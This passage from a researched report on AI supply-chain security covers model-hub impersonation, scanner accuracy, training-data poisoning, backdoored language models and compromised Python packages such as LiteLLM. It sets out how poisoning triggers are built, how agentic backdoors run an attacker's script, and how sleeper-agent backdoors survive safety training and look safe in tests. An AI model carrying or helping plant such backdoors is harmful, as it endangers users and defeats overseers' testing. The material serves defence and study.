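The company can still check the template itself by extracting it from the GGUF file and comparing it line by line with the one in the developer's official repository, where an added condition would stand out. Many people change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules, and the comparison flags those changes too. However, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Reviewing each distinct template once, and then only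 new ones, seems feasible for a platform of that size.

This evidence comes from experiments, and two of the researchers work for a security company, Pillar Security. The experiments show that the attack works and that current scans miss it, but not that criminals have used it. Criminals have exploited a different weakness of the platform, users' trust in a model's name.

### Why a model's name is not its identity

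Software usually requests a Hugging Face model by the name of the account followed by the name of the model. The request returns whatever files that account currently offers under that name, without confirming who controls the account or whether the files are the ones the company tested.

The simplest attack is to publish malware from an account that looks legitimate. In May 2026, someone published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under the account name "Open-OSS". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reproduced OpenAI's model card almost word for word and included a script, `loader.py`, that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the repository reached more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in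 under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated those figures, which makes them a poor measure of the number of victims, but they helped make the repository one of the most prominent on the site.

The malware ran only if the user started the script, and a safe weight format would not have protected a user who did. A scanner that examined only the weights would have found nothing malicious.

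An attacker can also take over a name that used to be genuine. Saraf and Balassiano, security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, explain how this works on Hugging Face in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). When an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then create a model with the old model's name, and any program that still requests that name will download the replacement.

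When an account is deleted, programs that use its models fail until somebody registers the name again, which warns users, but transferring the models first can remove that warning. Suppose one company buys another and moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so existing programs keep working. If the buyer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

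Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI still offered Hugging Face models whose owners had deleted their accounts, and marked those models as verified for deployment. The researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model that connected back to their server. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register.

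Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano warned in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained. Their tests show that a takeover is practical but don't measure how often attackers have carried one out.

They mainly recommend pinning, which means accepting only one exact version of a component. On Hugging Face, a developer can pin a model by requesting a specific commit, the saved state of a repository at one moment. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents and history. An attacker who recreates the repository with different files therefore gets a different identifier, and the company's request fails instead of returning the attacker's model. The developer must give the commit's identifier, because a branch name such as "main" points to the latest version.

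Pinning also protects against a malicious update from the genuine account, and it keeps the repository's template and configuration unchanged along with the weights. It doesn't help a company that chose a lookalike, because the company would have pinned the malware. Pinning can also leave a company without a model if the owner deletes the repository, so Saraf and Balassiano suggest keeping a scanned copy in storage that the company controls.

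### How many malicious models have researchers found?

Estimates of how many models contain malicious code vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. Verma and Patel cite a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,500. The platform has grown since that study.

In 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more models that contained malicious code. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the platform had not marked either as unsafe. One of its scanners apparently didn't recognise the format as pickle. The code looked like a test of a new method rather than part of a working campaign.

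According to Nguyen and colleagues, Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face uses, had carried out four million scans across 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. The 16,977 flagged models they traced came from Protect AI's database. That is more than 40 times JFrog's count, but a flag doesn't prove an attack. The flagged model that appeared most often in public code was a tiny test model belonging to Hugging Face.

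Qin and colleagues provide the newest figures, and they checked some of the flags by hand. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle-based files in their sample of popular repositories:

| Hugging Face's label | Files | Result of manual inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | Not part of the manual check |
| Caution | 2,998 | Not part of the manual check |
| Unsafe | 21 | All 21 harmless |
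| No valid result | 685 | All 685 harmless |

The researchers confirmed none of the 706 files they inspected as malicious. This is reassuring about the most suspicious-looking files in popular repositories, but an attack could still be hidden among the 8,838 files labelled "safe" or "caution". The sample also leaves out repositories with few downloads, where a newly uploaded malicious model would normally start.

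### How accurate are model scanners?

A scanner checks a model file for suspicious contents before anyone loads it. As of September 2025, Hugging Face was the only major model-sharing site with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Companies that download models elsewhere would need to run their own scanners.

Qin and colleagues tested three widely used scanners on the 706 harmless files and nine files that demonstrated attacks.

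| Scanner | Share of all files it could scan | False alarms among the harmless files it scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

These scanners raise false alarms because they mostly classify a file by the names of the functions it uses. Many of the harmless files marked "unsafe" were YOLO models that used a general-purpose Python function to rebuild part of the model. An attacker could use the same function to do harm, so its name alone doesn't show whether a file is safe. Fickling's default list of approved functions is so short that almost any real model will trigger a warning.

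ModelScan had a lower false-alarm rate, but this is less impressive because it failed to scan almost a third of the files. A company that treats unscanned files as safe would let all of those through.

Scanners also miss attacks. All three failed to scan seven of the demonstration files, even though a machine-learning framework would have loaded them. ModelScan scanned the other two and reported nothing wrong. In *PickleBall*'s separate tests, ModelScan missed nine malicious models, and another scanner, ModelTracer, missed 40 of 84. False alarms were much rarer in those tests, with 16 in total, so a scanner's measured accuracy depends heavily on the files the testers choose.

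Even the labels in such tests can be wrong. Qin and colleagues inspected one model from *PickleBall*'s malicious set, ran it in isolation, found it harmless and removed it from the set.

The DITTO scanner records how a file would use each suspicious function, then prompts a language model to judge whether that use makes sense for rebuilding a model. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. DITTO's developers also built the test set, so these results need independent confirmation, particularly against attackers who know how the scanner works.

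False-alarm rates matter so much because malicious models are rare. Suppose a platform scans a million pickle files and 400 are malicious, the same proportion as in JFrog's count. A scanner that caught all 400 but had PickleScan's false-alarm rate would also flag about 250,000 harmless files, and fewer than one alarm in 600 would be real. With DITTO's rate, the same scanner would flag about 7,000 harmless files, and roughly one alarm in 18 would be real.

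JFrog (2025) warns that constant false alarms make security teams less alert to real threats. The company claims that its own technology, which Hugging Face has added to its scans, reduces false alarms by 96%. But all 21 of the "unsafe" labels that Qin and colleagues checked a year later were wrong.

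## How do poisoned data and altered weights change a model's behaviour?

Training adjusts a model's weights until the model reproduces the patterns in its training data. An attacker can poison that data by adding examples of a false pattern, such as a trigger phrase followed by a harmful answer, which the model may then learn along with everything else. Someone who has a trained model can get the same result by training it further on bad examples or by editing its weights, and can then publish the altered version.

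### How bad data reaches a training set

Large image datasets are often only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user's software downloads the pictures from the original websites, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the publisher from distributing copies. Text datasets often draw on snapshots, complete copies of an editable site such as Wikipedia at a particular time. An attacker can poison either kind of dataset by changing a website it draws on. Attackers can also post text in public discussions and wait for a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, to pick it up.

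An outside labelling firm can also poison a private dataset by changing its labels. Developers share fine-tuning sets on registries, where an attacker can publish a poisoned set or add poisoned examples to someone else's. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learned a backdoor from a single instruction dataset and then showed it on more than ten tasks absent from that dataset. Poisoned examples about leave rules in the company assistant's fine-tuning set might therefore also affect its emails to suppliers.

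Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could do so and what it would cost.

### Split-view poisoning

In split-view poisoning, the content at a web address changes after the dataset's publisher has collected and reviewed it. A user who downloads the dataset a year later then gets a different picture from the one the publisher saw.

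The easiest way to cause this is to buy expired domain names. Website owners lose their domain names if they stop paying for them, and anyone can then register those names and serve new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are in the publisher's list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022 an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

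These shares are more than large enough to change a model's behaviour. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, it made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe for work in more than 90% of cases.

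The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domain. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests they received. Over six months they identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no pictures, so they didn't corrupt anyone's data.

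### Frontrunning poisoning

In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before somebody takes a snapshot of the site. The edit stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Wikipedia's editors often remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a training set.

The right moment was easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues found that English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, went through the articles in numerical order and worked at a nearly constant speed. The expected time for an article was therefore:

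time of snapshot ≈ start of this run + (time of previous snapshot − start of previous run)

If the last run reached an article nine hours after it began, the next run would probably reach it after about nine hours too. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. The attacker still has to choose between editing early, when an editor may undo the change before the snapshot, and editing late, when the snapshot may already have captured the article. The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Their estimates for the other language editions they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

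The researchers derived these figures from past edits and never edited Wikipedia themselves. Limits on how fast one person can edit, and bans on suspicious accounts, would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%, but a backdoor needs far less than that.

### Why hashes stop only one of these attacks

A publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by recording a hash of each image when collecting it. The user's software then hashes each downloaded image and discards any whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such datasets.

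Hashes help only if somebody checks them. Two older collections of face pictures, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but almost none of the download scripts the researchers examined checked them. Three datasets published in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

Strict hash checking also discards good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. Enforcing the hashes would therefore discard about 60% of the images still online, which gives developers a reason to skip the check.

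Hashes do not prevent frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot when the publisher computes the hash. Every user then receives the poisoned text with a matching hash. Wikipedia could counter this by taking its snapshots in random order, or by holding each snapshot back and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Subtle edits that look correct to a human reader would still get through.

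### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens. To poison 0.1% of them, an attacker would need 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. The documents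 were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder for a language model to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size tested, but the attack failed with 100.

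The poisoned documents contained 1,680 tokens on average, which gives their share of the largest model's training data:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The share was 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, more than 20 times as high, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models. One possible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution by clean data.

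The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so one dishonest contractor might supply enough poisoned examples. Researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

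A backdoor that produces gibberish is a nuisance that users notice at once. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to leak data, write insecure code or follow an attacker's orders. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about data theft and adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data.

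The percentage of poisoned data does matter if the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted different shares ε of the training data and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fitted Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where C and a vary with the model's size and the length of training. Simple theory predicts that a equals 2, because a little poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and error near the clean model's minimum grows with the square of that shift. The measured exponent was not a whole number, which the researchers tentatively attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful information in the data. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, so the formula may not hold for a few hundred poisoned documents.

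### From gibberish to harmful actions

The most direct evidence on harmful behaviour comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The attacker's goal was to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time, so one fixed command would give lasting control over the victim's machine.

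The researchers poisoned only the web text and kept all later training clean. They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on computers at the company Anthropic. An employee's ordinary request could supply this trigger, so an attacker would not need access to those computers.

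With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts with the path trigger and 10.5% of those with the rare punctuation. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt may be much lower. The agent almost never issued the command without the trigger and performed about as well as a clean model on ordinary tests.

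The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection as a fact, for example in a description of a routine software fix. With the path trigger, the factual documents achieved the 92.7% and the imitated conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of responding more easily than it corrects a belief. The factual documents are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing.

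The attack needed much more poison than the gibberish backdoor. Going by the document counts in the paper, 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The researchers did not test the more effective path trigger with less poison. They also used the same amount of training data in every run, so their results cannot show whether this kind of attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

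Larger models were more vulnerable. With the path trigger and factual documents, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the larger ones. It is unknown whether this trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

### Backdoors placed directly in weights or adapters

An attacker can download a model and alter it without poisoning anyone's training data. The attacker can fine-tune it on examples that contain a trigger, or calculate a change to particular weights that links a chosen input to a chosen output, then upload the result under a plausible name. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also lists backdoors that emerge only after the user has fine-tuned the model, so a company that tests such a model on arrival could find nothing wrong.

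The survey also describes a privacy attack. Someone who has tampered with published weights can later query a model the victim fine-tuned from them and learn whether a particular record was in the victim's private training data.

Attackers can also use adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without replacing its weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If W is one of the model's tables of weights, a LoRA adapter supplies two much smaller tables, B and A, and the software uses W + BA in place of W. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a typical small adapter for it might hold about 65,000. Developers like adapters because they take little computing power to train and are easy to share.

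Suppose the company adds an adapter from a registry to its assistant. The base model's file has not changed, so its hash still matches, but the assistant's behaviour now also depends on the adapter. The company therefore has to treat the adapter as a separate component with its own hash and publisher.

Attackers can also use adapters to make a backdoor more durable. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes PersistBD, a method for software-engineering agents, which applies a LoRA adapter to a model that already has a backdoor. The adapter strengthens the backdoor and makes it more compatible with the changes from later training.

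### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Most companies use a model only after they or its developer have trained it further. Poisoned data and weights would matter much less if that training reliably removed backdoors.

The best-known evidence that further training may not remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully until a trigger appeared, then do something harmful, such as writing code with security flaws. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) gives a specific year as an example of a trigger. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes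 made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safe in tests.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors through fine-tuning, which is more like an attacker publishing an altered model than slipping poisoned documents into web data. Later experiments covering both situations produced conflicting results.

| Source | Planted behaviour | Further training | What remained |
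|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo switches to German | At least 100 German questions with English answers | Less than 30% success |
| Souly and colleagues | Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switches to German | 2,000 similar examples | Almost nothing |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B complies with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | Almost nothing |
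| Hu and colleagues | A 4-billion-parameter agent runs a command after a file path | Example conversations, preference training and reinforcement learning | 92.7% success within 32 attempts |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) | A 1.3-billion-parameter model prefers the attacker's choice between two named things | Example conversations | Less than 15% of the original effect |

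The results disagree partly because the further training matched the backdoor more closely in some experiments than in others. In the first two experiments, Souly and colleagues knew that the backdoor produced German and trained the model to answer in English. A company that doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot do this. The Llama experiment is more encouraging because it used harmless examples that did not target the backdoor, although it needed a great many of them.

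Whether a backdoor survives later training also depends on the planted behaviour. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which Souly and colleagues discuss, found that backdoors producing gibberish survived, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' paper as further evidence of survival, but the paper's only tests of this, on the language-switching backdoor, are evidence against it.

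The effect of model size is unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found the opposite for preferences planted through public discussions. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in the larger ones. The results might differ because a preference can show up in many ordinary answers, where clean training could change it, while clean training may never affect a behaviour that needs a rare trigger. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

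*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many agents with backdoors and found that later fine-tuning erased some of the backdoors, weakened some and left some intact. It also cites evidence that backdoors made by editing weights can survive fine-tuning. On present evidence, fine-tuning a suspect model may remove a backdoor, but a company has no good reason to assume that the backdoor is gone.

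Testing before fine-tuning is also unreliable. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate was low at the end of pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The backdoor began to work after clean fine-tuning taught the model that format.

### Attacks observed in use

The experiments above used models that the researchers had trained or altered themselves. Evidence of similar attacks by criminals or governments is much thinner.

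Carlini and colleagues looked for real split-view attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M they found one match, owned by a domain dealer who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no malicious case in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M. The search covered only two image datasets and one method of attack, and its LAION data ended in August 2022, so it cannot rule out later attacks or attacks on text.

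MITRE ATLAS labels both compromised data and training data poisoning as Realized, but both categories cover more than hidden backdoors. The definition of compromised data that MITRE D3FEND reproduces, for example, includes datasets that carry traditional malware.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because harm caused by a backdoor may look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

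## How do compromised software packages and build systems reach AI systems?

A compromised package reaches an AI system when a developer or an automated process installs it, often because another package requires it. Attackers have registered package names that installers confuse with genuine ones, broken into the systems that build packages, stolen the credentials used to publish them, and inserted malicious code into a tool's source. There is much stronger evidence of real attacks through packages and build systems than through backdoors in models, and the victims include many AI developers.

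### Names that lead to the wrong package

Python developers usually install packages with pip, a program that looks up each package's name in a registry. Some projects keep their own packages on a separate server. In an attack called dependency confusion, someone publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as one of a project's own packages, and the installer fetches the public version instead.

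The torchtriton attack of December 2022 worked this way. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, required a torchtriton package that PyTorch kept in its own repository. An outsider registered the same name on PyPI. DevStyler quotes the maintainers as explaining that pip gave PyPI precedence over their repository. According to PyTorch Foundation's *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* (2022), people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip on those dates received the outsider's package, which ran a malicious program.

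The program could read usernames, files in the user's home folder and environment variables, which are settings where other programs often keep passwords. Bitdefender reports that it also looked for SSH keys, which give access to remote servers, and sent the data it collected out through encrypted DNS queries, the lookups computers use to find internet addresses. The package's creator claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, but Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* notes that nobody had verified this.

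PyTorch's maintainers renamed the dependency to "pytorch-triton" and took over the old name on PyPI, which protected only that name. Any other project that keeps a package on its own server has the same weakness if the package's name is still free on the public registry and the installer gives priority to the public version.

Attackers can also exploit coding assistants, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, note which nonexistent packages it recommends, and publish a malicious package under one of those names. Because the package now exists, the installer shows no error when a developer follows the same recommendation. MITRE ATLAS calls this technique Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060).

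In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

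The attack works only if models repeat an invented name. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced one, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten attempts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are a historical baseline, not an estimate of current assistants' error rates.

Pinning doesn't protect against this, so someone has to check that the package is what the assistant claimed before installing it. If an agent installs packages without asking, no one gets the chance to check.

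### Malicious code added during the build

Most large projects build their packages automatically. A build system collects the source code, runs tests, bundles the files and publishes the result. An attacker who controls this system can add code that never appears in the source, so people who review the source will not find it.

In December 2024, attackers compromised the build process of Ultralytics, a package for running YOLO image-recognition models. The package had almost 60 million downloads, according to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). The project used GitHub Actions, a service that runs build steps automatically. The attackers exploited a script injection, a flaw that lets text from an outsider become part of a command. For example, a build script might copy the title of a proposed change into a command without checking it. Someone had reported the flaw before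 the attack.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attackers then poisoned the build cache, where a build system keeps files to avoid fetching or creating them again. The official build used this cache and produced a malicious package even though the source code was clean.

The package installed a program that used the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours in total. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes how users noticed that the published code differed from the code on GitHub, and how one complained that the processor was running at 100%. A payload that quietly copied passwords would not have given users such a warning.

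The attackers then released a second round of malicious versions with an old PyPI token, a credential that lets its holder publish packages. The project had since adopted Trusted Publishing, which replaces such tokens with short-lived ones, but nobody had revoked the old token. PyPI could tell the two rounds apart because only the first carried signed records showing that it was published from the official build. A check for those records would have caught only the second round.

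### LiteLLM in March 2026: a security scanner opens the way

LiteLLM, which connects software to many model providers, had more than 95 million downloads a month at the time of the attack, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. Systems that run it often hold access keys for several AI services, which makes it a valuable target.

The attackers appear to have reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran during its builds. Trend Micro and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describe the main steps:

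1. In late February, an attacker exploited a badly configured build process in Trivy's own repository and stole an access token.
2. On 1 March, Aqua Security, the company that develops Trivy, disclosed the theft and began replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.
3. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to change 76 of the 77 version labels in the repository of Trivy's GitHub Actions component. The labels now pointed to code that stole credentials.
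4. On 24 March, LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning a version. The malicious code took the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.
5. The attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

Some details of the fourth step remain uncertain. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that its developers believe Trivy was the source of the compromise, while OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, states this as fact. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* agrees that the attackers used stolen credentials, but says that the machine and channel are unconfirmed.

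If this account is right, the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers ran to make their builds safer. A scanner often has access to the passwords and tokens of the system it checks, so malicious code in the scanner can reach them without a separate break-in. On 23 March the same attackers also compromised KICS, a Checkmarx scanner that looks for unsafe settings in cloud systems. Companies therefore have to pin and verify their security scanners as carefully as any other component, and keep them away from credentials the scanners don't need.

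#### What the malicious versions did

LiteLLM version 1.82.7 carried the malware in the code of its gateway, the server that passes requests to model providers. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even if the user's program never loaded LiteLLM.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware then collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run containers together, the malware read the cluster's stored secrets and then tried to install a lasting backdoor on every machine in the cluster. Removing the package would not have removed that backdoor or made the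 stolen credentials safe.

#### How a mistake by the attackers exposed them

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, found the attack because the malware contained a bug. An engineer was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with an MCP plugin that needed LiteLLM, which the engineer had not chosen to install. The startup file launched a second copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched another copy, and this repeated until the computer crashed.

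Callum McMahon of FutureSearch used Anthropic's Claude to investigate. According to Willison (2026), Claude confirmed in an isolated container that a fresh download contained the malicious code, and suggested PyPI's security address for reporting it. Meanwhile, someone used the LiteLLM owner's account to close the public report on GitHub, and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the owner's accounts too.

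#### How long the malware was available, and to how many people

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the malicious LiteLLM versions were quarantined, meaning PyPI stopped offering them, 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM says they were online for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the registry and received the reports. The first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before any report.

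PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It also used this number to estimate how many installations accept whatever version is newest. People and automated systems normally installed LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which gives:

1,700 × 152 minutes ≈ 258,000 expected installations

119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were not pinned to a version, assuming the attack happened at a time of average demand. There were fewer victims than downloads, because one automated system may download the same package many times a day.

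Many users' exposure depended on whether somebody else had pinned LiteLLM to an exact version. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that required LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM reports that its official container image was safe because it used pinned packages. PyPI recommends lock files, which list the exact version and hash of every package. A list of version numbers alone gives weaker protection because it doesn't identify the files.

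In August 2026, the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). If a company's domain appears in the archive, data connected with the company leaked, but the attackers did not necessarily enter its main network.

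### How one stolen credential leads to the next

A developer's computer often holds credentials for publishing other packages. Malware that steals these credentials lets attackers compromise those packages, whose users may also be developers. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as the malware keeps finding new credentials.

The attack on LiteLLM was one stage of such a campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to CanisterWorm, a worm on npm, and then to KICS and LiteLLM. On 27 March the attackers published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for using a phone and messaging service. These stayed online for 3 hours and 42 minutes. The ransomware group Vect later announced a partnership with TeamPCP. Akamai regards the partnership as a serious threat to anyone whose credentials the attackers already held.

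A worm automates the cycle by using the credentials it finds to publish infected versions of more packages. Shai-Hulud, the best-known example, spread through npm in September 2025. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a related campaign they called "Mini Shai-Hulud". It included the attack on TanStack described earlier and also reached two PyPI packages, as LiteLLM reports.

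One of those PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of "mistralai", which developers use to call Mistral's models. The malware ran when a program loaded the package. LiteLLM also connects to those models, but it sends requests directly over the web without the package, so its users were safe from this attack. Using fewer packages gives attackers fewer ways to compromise a project.

### LiteLLM in October 2026: the official pipeline builds the malware

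After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, they moved it to a private repository, signed their container images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. On 21 October, attackers nevertheless got the official release system to build, sign and publish a malicious version. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's account of how it happened:

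1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a master key for an internal platform that ran coding agents. Staff noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token counted as having already passed two-factor login, so GitHub did not ask for another check.
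3. With the owner's access, the attacker ran build jobs that collected more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
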